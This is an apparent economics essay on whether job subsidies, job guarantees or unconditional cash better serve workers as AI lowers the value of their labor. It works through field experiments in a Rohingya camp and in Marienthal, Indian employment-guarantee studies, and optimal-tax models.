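Some of a job's benefits besides pay are no reason for a subsidy, because the worker already counts them when she decides whether to take the job. Suppose she would want $11 an hour to work alone at a dull task, but values having colleagues and somewhere to go at $3 an hour. She will then take a sociable job for as little as $8, her reservation wage. A government that added the $3 when it decided on a subsidy would count it twice. Most lottery winners keep working, so many people evidently count what a job gives them besides money.

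Other benefits don't affect her decision. She may not realize that years at home could dull her memory. Her children or neighbors may also gain from her having a job, and she has little reason to give their gains full weight. In the deep fall, these two kinds of benefit would have to total $4 an hour for the job to be worth creating, because the work is worth $4 an hour and takes time she values at $8. A government therefore needs to know whether people see the benefits of work for themselves, as well as whether work makes them happier.

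### Work and equal cash in a refugee camp

About 780,000 Rohingya fled Myanmar for Bangladesh in 2017, and Bangladeshi law bars them from formal jobs. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues recruited 745 adults in the camps who had not worked for two weeks, and randomly divided 149 neighborhoods into three groups.

In 83 neighborhoods, participants got a job for eight weeks. Four times a day, they walked around and marked on picture sheets what 15 neighbors were doing. The job took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average, and paid 150 taka ($1.77) a day, or 71 cents an hour. In 33 other neighborhoods, participants did no work but received 450 taka a week, the same as the workers averaged, for answering a five-minute survey. In the remaining 33, participants got 50 taka for the survey.

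An index of mental and social wellbeing rose by 0.21 among the workers, compared with the group that got 50 taka. It rose by 0.06 among those who got cash equal to the workers' pay, which could be due to chance. At the start, 78% of the refugees had screened positive for depression, and the job lowered the rate by ten percentage points. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which makes it less likely that they were only telling interviewers what the interviewers wanted to hear. Some of the gains remained six weeks after the work ended.

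Hussam and colleagues then offered the workers one more week of work and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. About 70% would work for nothing (the abstract gives 66%). About 55% would do so even when they could instead earn 200 taka for answering a short survey. That sum was 44% of a normal week's pay and slightly more than the average refugee's savings.

This is strong evidence that the job was worth more than its pay, but weaker evidence for subsidies. People who will work for nothing already know what work does for them, and an employer with any use for them could hire them without public money. These workers lacked employers and the legal right to work. However, they were asked only after eight weeks on the job. If they had underestimated the benefits at first, a short subsidy to let people try a job might be enough.

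The gains also seem to have depended on family roles. Men who got the job ranked themselves higher within their families, while men who got only cash ranked themselves slightly lower. Women ranked themselves higher with either the job or the cash. The refugees also had few other ways to fill their time, and spent about eight hours a day on activities such as napping or sitting idle. Hussam and colleagues warn against assuming similar effects elsewhere, and the example worker would have far more to do at home.

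### The job guarantee in Marienthal

Marienthal, a settlement south of Vienna, lost its only large factory in the Great Depression. In a 1933 study, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel showed that the unemployed there had lost far more than income. Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people a daily structure, regular activity, social contact, a shared purpose and a recognized place in society.

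In October 2020 the regional employment service began to guarantee a job to every resident of the municipality that includes Marienthal who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped design the program and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. They sorted 62 eligible people into pairs with similar histories and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier. After about eight weeks of training, some went to ordinary employers, with the state paying all their labor costs for three months and two-thirds for another nine. Most joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. They earned the minimum set by collective agreements, about €1,500 a month. Anyone could refuse a job without losing benefits, but everyone who was offered one accepted.

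| Outcome in February 2021 | Already in the program's jobs | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days employed since the program began | 53% | 6% |
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 |
| Index of work's benefits (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Wellbeing (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Freedom from depression (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.64 (not significant) |

Only about 42 people answered the survey, but a comparison with similar unemployed people in other towns gave much the same results a year later.

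No group in Marienthal got the same income without a job, so some of the gain may have come from money. The index of work's benefits averages six items. Financial strain improved most and accounts for about 31% of the total rise. The other five items, which correspond to Jahoda's list, rose by about 0.09 on average. Kasy and Lehner doubt that an extra €390 a month could explain effects this large, and the refugee experiment supports their view, though in a very different place.

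They found no sign that the guaranteed jobs displaced other workers. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, and short-term unemployment did not visibly rise. This is a weak test, because total unemployment fell by only about one point relative to a weighted mix of similar towns, and when they ran the same calculation for 25 towns without a program, about three in ten had at least as large a fall.

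The guarantee raised public spending per eligible person by 28%, from €850 to €1,092 a month. The extra cost was small because the state would otherwise have paid unemployment benefits. Over three and a half years, participants worked 555 days more than similar people elsewhere, and 518 of those days were in subsidized jobs. As with Denmark's flexjobs, the gains in employment mostly lasted only as long as the subsidy.

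The people in Marienthal already believed that work was good for them. One 60-year-old had sent more than 600 job applications in three years. As in the camp, the obstacle was a lack of employers, and the same would be true if AI made most people's work nearly worthless.

### What guaranteed jobs do to private pay

A guaranteed job can raise the pay of people who never take one. If the example worker can always get a public job at $11 an hour, her employer has to offer about that much to keep her. After the partial fall, the employer pays her $8.40 an hour for work worth $12, so it could match the offer and still make a dollar an hour.

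The best evidence that this happens comes from India, where a 2005 law promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a reform that made the program's payments more reliable, which the government introduced first in randomly chosen areas. They reported in 2023 that earnings in participating households rose by 14%, and that 86% of the income gain came from outside the program, because private employers paid more and hired more. Employment grew most where a few landowners held most of the land, which suggests that workers had gained bargaining power. Clément Imbert and John Papp had earlier also found that the program raised private wages, but that it drew people away from private work.

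A job guarantee that pays more than a worker's labor is worth to a private employer draws the worker away from that employer. Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic member of Congress, reintroduced a resolution in September 2026 that calls for a job for every American adult who wants one. The federal government would fund the program and local communities would run it, with jobs in areas such as childcare, care for older people and public transit, according to a release from her office, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026). The jobs would pay at least $25 an hour, the Main Street Independent reports in *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

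The guaranteed $25 an hour is about 94% of the US median wage, and more than the $20 that the example worker's hour is worth even today. Her employer could not match it, so she would probably leave a job that needs no subsidy for one that does. Pressley's office expects the guarantee to push low-wage employers to pay more, and many could, but others would close or automate. The Marienthal program paid about 45% of the municipality's average wage, and only people who had been out of work for nine months qualified. The finding that it displaced nobody is therefore little evidence of what a $25 job open to everyone would do.

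A separate bill would test the idea on a smaller scale by funding guarantees in up to 15 areas of high unemployment, according to the Office of Sen. Cory Booker's *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot* (2026).

### Why unemployment hurts more than retirement

Most retired people do well without a job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by four Google DeepMind researchers, tries to explain why.

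Losing a job lowers people's life satisfaction and harms their mental health by more than the lost income explains. Studies of plant closures, where people lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to their health, show that job loss itself does harm. In Denmark, workers who lost their jobs this way were 79% more likely to die that year than similar workers, and still 11% more likely 20 years later. But unemployed people's mood from hour to hour is often no worse than that of employed people, probably because they spend more of the day on things they enjoy.

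About 70% of retirees show little change in wellbeing when they stop working. Another 25% go through a dip and recover, and about 5% improve. These figures leave out people who died within about eight years of retiring, so they may be too favorable.

In a German study, unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and started to count as retired, though their income and daily routine hardly changed. A study of several European countries found that depression among unemployed people fell by 23% when they passed the early retirement age. They still weren't working, so part of the harm of unemployment must have come from being someone who was supposed to have a job.

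Chan and colleagues name three factors that decide how people fare without a job. The first is choice. The 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced to retire fare much worse than the rest, and among mothers at home, those who want a job fare worst. The second is whether people can find work's benefits elsewhere, for example by volunteering. The third is their society, including how strongly it expects people to work and how well it supports those who don't. In one study, depression after plant closures rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European workers.

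A subsidized job frees its holder from the stigma of unemployment, but it may add to the stigma of those still without work. A British study found that unemployment hurts people less when their partner, or others of the same sex in their region, are also out of work. Each extra job might therefore do some harm to those who remain unemployed, and a government would have to subtract that harm from the job's benefits to others.

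The value of a job beyond its pay also depends on how widely work loses its market value. If AI displaces people in only a few occupations, everyone else will still expect them to work, so having a job will matter a lot to them. If most people are out of work, that expectation will probably weaken, and a job will lose part of its benefit. That could take a generation, however, which would be little comfort to people who lost their jobs early.

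Better memory may be the clearest benefit of work that people overlook. Researchers who compared countries with different pension ages found that early retirement lowers scores on memory tests, and few people probably consider this when they decide to retire.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would fall well short of what people need. Their evidence supports this less firmly than they suggest, because they left out the basic income trials. A payment that lets people leave bad jobs also gives them more choice, the factor Chan and colleagues stress most. In the German trial, wellbeing gains outlasted the payments, but most recipients had jobs, so the trial can't show how people would feel with an income and no prospect of work.

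### Would a job that nobody needs do the same?

Both experiments offered work with a purpose. The refugees were told that aid organizations needed better data on how people in the camps spend their time. In Marienthal, staff matched jobs to people's skills, and some participants proposed their own projects, such as a bike trail and repairs to the local museum. A parallel study of the Marienthal program by sociologists Hannah Quinz and Jörg Flecker concluded that the program's benefits depended on the work having a purpose.

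There is little direct evidence on pointless work, and most of it comes from short experiments. In one, Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid students to build Lego figures, paying less for each one than for the last. Students stopped after about seven figures when the experimenter took each finished one apart in front of them, and after nearly eleven when the figures stayed on the desk. So people ask for more money to do work that visibly comes to nothing, which would make such a job more expensive to subsidize.

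Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang got a more hopeful result in 2010. Their participants mostly chose to sit idle when they had no reason to do anything, but even a flimsy reason got them to keep busy. Those who kept busy felt happier, even if they had no choice about it. If that held for jobs, make-work would offer a benefit that people overlook. But these participants were busy for only minutes, and a task that is better than idleness for fifteen minutes may make people miserable over ten years.

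Surveys suggest that few people see their own work as pointless. Robert Dur and Max van Lent found that about 8% of workers across 47 countries considered their jobs socially useless, and that those workers were less satisfied. Hussam and colleagues cite another study, in which 94% of people in jobs that sociologists had described as useless or alienating found their work meaningful.

The Gulf states come closest to a large-scale test. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, often with light duties. According to Chan and colleagues, public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones, but their better pay and greater security could explain the difference. Many young citizens stayed unemployed while waiting for a government post. After oil prices fell in 2014, governments found it hard to move people into private jobs,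 partly because citizens had come to expect more than private employers would pay.

Work that AI can do for 50 cents an hour can still be useful. If the example worker visits lonely people or tends a public garden, someone benefits. But she would know that a machine could have done the work, and no study has tested how much that would bother her. People enjoy growing vegetables that they could buy for less, but they choose to do it and can stop when they like.

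A subsidized job might also be much shorter than a normal one. The refugees worked about seven and a half hours a week. Among older adults, the benefits of volunteering appear at one hour a week and grow little beyond two, though many of these studies can't rule out that healthier people volunteer more. In the near-zero case, each hour of the example worker's time costs $7.50 more than it produces, which is $300 for a 40-hour week but about $56 for a week like the refugees'. If most of the benefits come with the first few hours, the extra $244 a week for a full-time guaranteed job would add little. Nobody has yet compared short and long guaranteed jobs.

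## Do payments tied to a job beat unconditional ones as the value of work falls?

Suppose the government can spend $5 for every hour the example worker might work. It can pay her only if she takes a job, or it can pay her whether or not she works. If she stays home with the money, she has $5 and an hour of her own time, which is worth $8 to her because that is her reservation wage. If she works, she has $5 plus her wage, which equals the value of her work if employers compete fully. The $5 is the same in both cases, so she is better off working only if her work is worth more than $8 an hour.

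Some of a job's benefits don't enter her decision, so subsidized work beats the same amount of cash without work when:

value of the hour + benefits she does not count > reservation wage

If an hour of work is worth $12, work comes out $4 ahead even without the uncounted benefits. If it is worth $4, those benefits would have to reach $4 an hour for work to break even, and at 50 cents they would have to reach $7.50.

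Even when working is better than staying home, the government may have no reason to make a payment depend on it. A person who gets $5 whether or not she works would still take a job at $12 an hour if the law allowed it. Tying the payment to a job improves her choice only when she would otherwise stay home and the uncounted benefits make the work worthwhile. If she values her time at home at $8 an hour and those benefits are $3 an hour, her work must be worth between $5 and $8 an hour.

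### What each option costs

A full-time job at $15 an hour leaves the example worker $7 an hour, or $14,560 a year, better off than staying home. The table shows what the government would have to spend each year to give her the same gain in other ways.

| Case | Subsidy to her employer for a $15 job | Cash, if she can work at any wage | Cash, if a $15 floor keeps her out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
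| Partial fall ($12.00) | $6,240 | $6,240 | $14,560 |
| Deep fall ($4.00) | $22,880 | $14,560 | $14,560 |
| Near-zero case ($0.50) | $30,160 | $14,560 | $14,560 |

In the partial fall, cash costs no more than the subsidy if the worker can take a $12 job and add the cash to her pay. If the $15 minimum wage stays, the subsidy is $8,320 cheaper because it lets her do work that the minimum wage would otherwise prevent. The subsidy costs $8,320 more than cash in the deep fall and $15,600 more in the near-zero case.

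These comparisons count her time as worth $8 an hour. A government that cares only about her income would reach a different answer, because the subsidized job costs it less than giving her the same $31,200 a year in cash. Her work is worth something, so the job saves the government $8,320 a year in the deep fall and $1,040 in the near-zero case. Much of the disagreement about requiring work is about whether the time of people who receive help should count as a cost.

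### Why governments tie aid to work

A government that offered $14,560 a year to people whose work had lost its value would have to identify them. It can see who has no earnings, but not who could earn more. Suppose it paid everyone without a job. Someone who earns $14 an hour for work worth $20 an hour to her employer would do better to quit, because without the payment, working leaves her only $12,480 a year better off than staying home.

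When she quits, society loses work worth $20 an hour and gains time worth $8, a net loss of $24,960 a year. Paying cash to a displaced worker instead of subsidizing a $4 job avoids a loss of $8,320 a year, so one productive person who quits cancels out the savings from three displaced workers. If the value of work has fallen to $4 for nearly everyone, few people have a productive job to leave, so this problem mostly disappears.

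Paying everyone, working or not, would mean no one had to quit a job to qualify. But paying $14,560 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.9 trillion annually, and the taxes to fund it would reduce the reward for working.

The economist Emmanuel Saez worked out how to balance these effects in *Optimal Income Transfer Programs* (2002). In the simplest version of the model, each person can do one kind of job, i, and chooses only whether to do it. The best policy satisfies:

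(T_i − T_0)/(c_i − c_0) = (1 − g_i)/η_i

T_i is the tax that a worker in job i pays, and T_0 is the tax that someone without a job pays. Either is negative if the person receives money on balance. c_i and c_0 are what each has left to spend, so c_i − c_0 is the reward for taking the job. η_i is the percentage by which the number of people in the job grows when this reward rises by 1%. g_i is the value the government places on an extra dollar for these workers, relative to a dollar spread evenly over everybody.

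The formula comes from comparing the benefit and cost of giving each worker in job i one more dollar. For every 100 workers, the government spends $100 and values the result at 100g_i. The extra dollar also draws 100η_i/(c_i − c_0) more people into the job, and each of them changes public revenue by T_i − T_0. At the best policy, the value of the extra dollars plus the total change in revenue equals the $100 spent.

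Suppose g is 1.1 and η is 0.5. The right side is then −0.2, so the government should pay a worker more than someone without a job. The difference should be 20% of the total reward for working, or 25% of the wage. As long as g and η stay the same, the best subsidy remains 25% of the wage, so it shrinks in dollars as the wage falls. If wages equal the value of work, the subsidy is $5 an hour for work worth $20, $3 at $12, $1 at $4 and about 13 cents at 50 cents. In the deep fall, $4 plus a $1 subsidy would not bring the example worker back to work.

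In reality g and η would change. Low-paid workers would become poorer as their wages fell, which would raise g and the subsidy. With η still at 0.5, the subsidy would reach the $4 she needs in the deep fall if g rose to 1.25. In the near-zero case, g would have to be about 1.47 to give her the $7.50 she would need. The formula also assumes that employers don't cut wages in response to the subsidy, as they did in Rothstein's simulation, and it leaves out any benefits of work that people overlook.

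Saez found that the best system depends on how people respond to pay. If pay mostly affects whether people work, the best system looks like the EITC, with a small payment to people without earnings. If it mostly affects how much they work, the best system is a negative income tax, with a larger payment to people without earnings.

### Can a government save money by paying people not to work?

Kasy argues that a subsidy like the EITC wastes public money because it pays people to do work they would otherwise skip. In his example, two workers each get $7.50 a week from the EITC and an unemployed man gets nothing. The government cuts the workers' payments to $7 and gives the unemployed man $1. One worker then quits, so the government pays him $1 instead of $7 and saves $6. It splits the savings between the two people without jobs, who now get $4 each. Spending is still $15 a week, but $8 of it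 now goes to people with no earnings. Kasy calls this a "magic bucket", in contrast to the "leaky bucket", economists' metaphor for the losses when governments move money from rich to poor.

The example works because everyone in it costs the government less when not working. Suppose a fourth person has a better job and pays $10 a week in tax. If she quits and claims the $4, the government loses $14. Saez's formula takes both kinds of response into account, so it can recommend a work subsidy even if the government cares most about people without jobs. But as AI lowers wages, there are fewer well-paid workers whose taxes the government could lose, and Kasy's example describes the whole economy better.

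### Work requirements as a way to find out who needs help

Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued in 1992 that a government could require work from people who receive aid even if the work was useless. The work takes up time, so people who could earn more elsewhere would rather keep their jobs than claim the aid. People with no better option would still claim it.

Suppose a program pays $12,000 a year to people without a job, and all of them value their time at $8 an hour. A man who can earn $12 an hour gains $8,320 a year from full-time work after subtracting the value of his time, so he would quit and claim the payment. If the program requires 500 hours a year of unpaid work, the payment is worth only $8,000 to him, and he keeps his job. A woman who could earn only $4 an hour claims the payment either way, but the requirement takes up $4,000 worth of her time. The requirement is worthwhile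 if it keeps at least one person like him at work for every two people like her.

As wages fall, the program has to require more hours to have the same effect. If the man's wage drops to $9, his job is worth only $2,080 a year more to him than staying home, so the program would have to require more than 1,240 hours to stop him from claiming. Each person who needed the payment would then lose time worth about $9,900. Once nearly everyone's pay is below $8, almost nobody has a better option, and the requirement mostly wastes people's time.

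Besley and Coate assumed that the government wants to guarantee a minimum income at the lowest cost to taxpayers, and they gave no weight to recipients' time. Under these assumptions, a work requirement can be worthwhile even if it takes up much of recipients' time, but only if it deters some people from claiming.

### Who should stop working first

Korinek and Juelfs ask what an ideal planner would do if machines took over more of the economy. The planner knows how productive each person is, can decide who works and who gets what, and cares about everyone equally. The planner gives everyone the same income and has the most productive people work the most. As the economy grows richer or human work becomes less valuable, the least productive people stop working first, because output falls least when they do, and eventually nobody has to work.

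Each person should stop working when the value of an hour's work falls below v′(1)/u′(c − c₀). Here v′(1) is the welfare that someone who isn't working loses by giving up a first hour of leisure, c is income, c₀ is the cost of subsistence, and u′ is the value of an extra dollar. An extra dollar is worth less to richer people, so the threshold rises with income.

If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income above subsistence, as in a common version of the model, the reservation wage doubles when that income doubles. In the town of 100 jobs worth between $15 and $35 an hour, everyone's reservation wage was $8. If it rose to $16 and the value of the work stayed the same, about 5 people would stop working. If AI also cut the value of every job by 40%, about 58 would. Falling wages and rising income from machines both push people out of work, and the effect is much larger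 when they happen together.

People who enjoy their work enough would keep doing it even if it produced nothing, like the refugees who were willing to work for no pay.

A subsidy is justified only by what a person's choice leaves out. Korinek and Juelfs give the best subsidy for an hour of work as:

s = [ᾱ x̄′(ā) + α x′(a) − α̂ x′(â)] / u′(c)

The first term is the benefit to other people. ᾱ is how much an hour of her work adds to shared goods such as social ties or political stability, and x̄′(ā) is the value of a little more of them when society already has ā. The rest is the benefit to the worker that she overlooks. α is how much an hour of work gives her in structure, company and purpose, and α̂ is how much she thinks it gives her. x′ is the value of a little more of these benefits, measured at either their true level, a, or the level she perceives, â. Dividing by u′(c) converts the total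 into dollars.

If an hour of the example worker's job gives other people benefits worth $1.50, and gives her benefits worth $3.50 that she believes are worth $1, the subsidy should be $4 an hour, which is the $1.50 plus the $2.50 she overlooks. This amount does not depend on the value of what she produces, so it does not have to shrink as wages fall. If she produces $12 an hour, she would work with or without the subsidy. At $4, the subsidy raises her pay to $8, where she is indifferent between working and staying home. At 50 cents, she would get $4.50 and stay home, which is also the right choice for society. The subsidy can be negative if work does harm, for example by adding to traffic or encouraging people to compete for status.

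Growth raises the dollar value of these benefits because richer people will pay more for company or a stable society. But it raises the reservation wage in the same way. If income above subsistence doubled, the benefits would be worth $8 an hour and her time $16. Work worth $4 an hour would then fall $4 short instead of breaking even.

Korinek and Juelfs also show that unconditional income raises wages and lets workers ask for better conditions. Cutting benefits has the opposite effect. As in Kasy's version of this argument, wages would not rise where firms could rent machines at a fixed price to do the same job.

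The least realistic assumption is that the planner knows how productive each person is. If everyone got the same income and productive people had to work more, they would have a reason to hide their productivity. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that an ideal benchmark ignores incentives and the cost of raising taxes, so their results are best read as the goal a real policy should approach. Not knowing who is productive matters less as the value of work falls, because society loses less when a capable person stays home.

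### The case for wage subsidies

Edmund Phelps made the best-known argument for paying people through jobs in *Rewarding Work* (1997). He argued that low wages lead people to drop out of work, and that neighborhoods then suffer from dependency, crime and the loss of role models. Neither the worker nor the employer takes this harm into account, so a subsidy to employers of low-paid workers could leave everybody better off. In *The Once and Future Worker* (2018), the policy writer Oren Cass argued that people need to contribute as producers as well as consume, and that steady work supports families and communities. The economist Scott Sumner has long preferred wage subsidies to minimum wages, because a subsidy raises low pay without making anyone too expensive to hire.

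Cass proposes a subsidy of half the difference between a worker's wage and a target such as $15 an hour. The table compares this with the subsidies from the examples above, which are 25% of the wage under Saez's formula and $4 an hour for benefits that people overlook. Its figures apply when there is no wage floor and the wage equals the value of the work.

| Value of an hour's work | 25% of the wage | Fixed amount for overlooked benefits | Half the gap to $15 |
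|---|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $1.50 |
| $4.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $5.50 |
| $0.50 | $0.13 | $4.00 | $7.25 |

Only Cass's subsidy would clearly bring the example worker back to work in the deep fall. She would take home $9.50 an hour and be $1.50 better off than if she stayed home. Giving her the $5.50 subsidy as unconditional cash would make her $5.50 better off, so requiring the job leaves her $4 an hour worse off. Her community would have to gain at least that much for the job to be worthwhile. In the near-zero case, even Cass's subsidy would leave her 25 cents short of her reservation wage.

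Phelps and Cass could reply that the gains to families and neighborhoods are worth far more than $4 an hour. They may be, but the studies of work's other benefits did not put a dollar value on those benefits, and participants already seemed to recognize many of them. Some of the gains may also come from living in a place where most people work, in which case subsidizing a few jobs would not bring them back.

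A better reason to subsidize work is that its value may fall only temporarily. Suppose the value of the example worker's output falls to $4 an hour for a year and then returns to $20. Subsidizing her job for that year wastes $8,320, because each hour produces $4 of output and uses time worth $8. But if losing the job would leave her searching for six months after the recovery, society would lose $12,480 of output beyond the value of her time, so keeping the job costs less. If the value of her work never recovers, the same subsidy wastes $8,320 every year.

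### The case for unconditional income

Kasy also argues that a basic income gives people the freedom to leave an abusive partner or employer, while those who depend on a work subsidy cannot safely leave their jobs. A basic income also supports people who care for children or elderly parents without pay.

Unpaid care matters for the break-even rule because an hour at home can also have benefits the worker doesn't fully count. If the example worker would spend her free hour looking after her father, and the time is worth $3 more to him than she takes into account, the job has to be worth $3 more to beat it. A subsidy based only on the uncounted benefits of paid work will draw some people away from more valuable work at home.

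Korinek and Juelfs add that people disagree about what work is good for, so a government that requires work imposes one group's view on everyone else. They would support jobs for people who want them during the transition, but expect society to eventually find better ways to provide company, structure and purpose than paying people to do work of little value. They favor a basic income for everyone if machines can do people's work for less than people need to live on, because most people would then need support and there would be little point in checking who qualified.

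They propose starting with a small basic income now and tying it to the share of national income that does not go to workers, so that the payment would grow automatically if AI shifted income from workers to the owners of machines. Large payments are not yet affordable. They calculated in 2022 that paying every American $1,000 a month would use up almost all federal revenue.

Kasy also expects universal payments to be politically safer, since a program that benefits most voters is harder to cut than one for the poor. But the EITC is popular partly because its recipients work, as Kasy acknowledges, and many voters might resent paying people who could work but choose not to. That resentment would probably fade if few people could find work worth doing, but perhaps not quickly enough to help those displaced first.

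### Plans for an uncertain future

Nobody knows how far the value of work will fall, so some proposals aim for policies that would work reasonably well in every case. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, rates 24 labor, welfare and tax policies under scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that needs no labor. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, with support for particular industries. The ratings come from an automated method that uses multiple agents, so they are structured judgments, not new evidence of the policies' effects.

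Jacobs and Imas (2026), two economists at Google DeepMind, judge 11 policies in their essay *Economic Policy for AGI* by how much they would protect people's welfare and agency, whether they could be put into practice, and how well they would hold up across scenarios. The essay appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute, whose articles are not Google's official view, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

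A negative income tax pays more as earnings fall. Under the version that pays $12,000 at zero income and takes back 50 cents per dollar earned, the example worker gets nothing today, because she earns $29,120. If she loses her job in the deep fall, she gets $12,000 without any change in the law, while her EITC stops.

The negative income tax works worst in the partial fall. Suppose her wage is the full $12. Her payment shrinks by $6 for each hour she works, so she gains only $6 an hour. That is less than the $8 her time is worth, so she stops working, and society loses work that was worth $4 an hour more than her time. To keep her at work, the government could reduce the payment by no more than a third of her earnings. The payment would then continue up to an income of $36,000 instead of $24,000, which would cost more and give more people a smaller reward for working.

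Anthropic (2026) would instead change policies as unemployment rises. It would start with wage insurance and tax credits for firms that keep workers and move them into new roles, then expand unemployment benefits and add rules that slow how quickly firms replace workers. If unemployment exceeded its historical peaks, benefits would gradually stop depending on former wages and move toward a common minimum. Anthropic lists a basic income and public funds that own shares in AI companies among the options for that stage, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

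Anthropic also warns that some of its early measures could do harm if the demand for work fell permanently, because they would strengthen the link between income and jobs. It expects to phase them out in that case. Retention credits, for example, are wasteful unless work will recover its value. A government would have to judge whether the fall was temporary or permanent while it was happening, and firms receiving the credits would lobby to keep them.

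Unemployment is also an unreliable signal. If the law allowed it, people with no other income would work for $4 an hour, and the statistics would count them as employed. Others would stop looking for work and drop out of the unemployment rate. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, the share of people in the labor force and labor's share of income. The choice between subsidies and cash depends most on how the value of people's work compares with what their time is worth to them, which governments do not measure.

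Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains could become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor (Hogg 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). These companies sell the technology that would cause the disruption. Their willingness to pay more tax is some evidence that they take the problem seriously, but they also have an interest in solutions that let them keep selling the technology.

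### Paying for it when wages are no longer the main tax base

Governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so they would collect a smaller share of national income if AI moved income from workers to owners. Suppose labor earns $60 of every $100 and pays 30% in tax, while capital earns $40 and pays 15%. The government collects $24. If labor's share fell to 20% and the economy did not grow, it would collect $18. If the economy also doubled in size, it would collect $36, which is more money but a smaller share of income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing unusually high profits where possible, because investors would still put money into those businesses. Taxing the ordinary return that persuades people to invest would leave the economy with less capital. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* reports that OpenAI has also proposed relying more on taxes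 on profits and capital gains, including a tax on automated labor. A country that acted alone might drive capital abroad, so *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that a basic income funded this way would probably require international cooperation.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers both taxing capital and public ownership of it. Trammell and Ho, in a 2026 Epoch AI article, compare proposals for distributing the gains from AI but leave aside how governments would raise the money. A public fund could pay dividends to everyone, but at a return of 4% a year it would need $364,000 per person to pay each person $14,560 a year. Building up that much would take a long time unless companies gave the fund shares, as Sam Altman has proposed. The government could also tax workers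 whose skills AI makes more valuable to support the workers AI replaces. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that keeping the relative gap between the two groups' pay constant requires a tax rate that keeps rising as AI improves. Its model assumes that people work the same amount whatever they are paid, so wage subsidies and cash have the same effect in the model.
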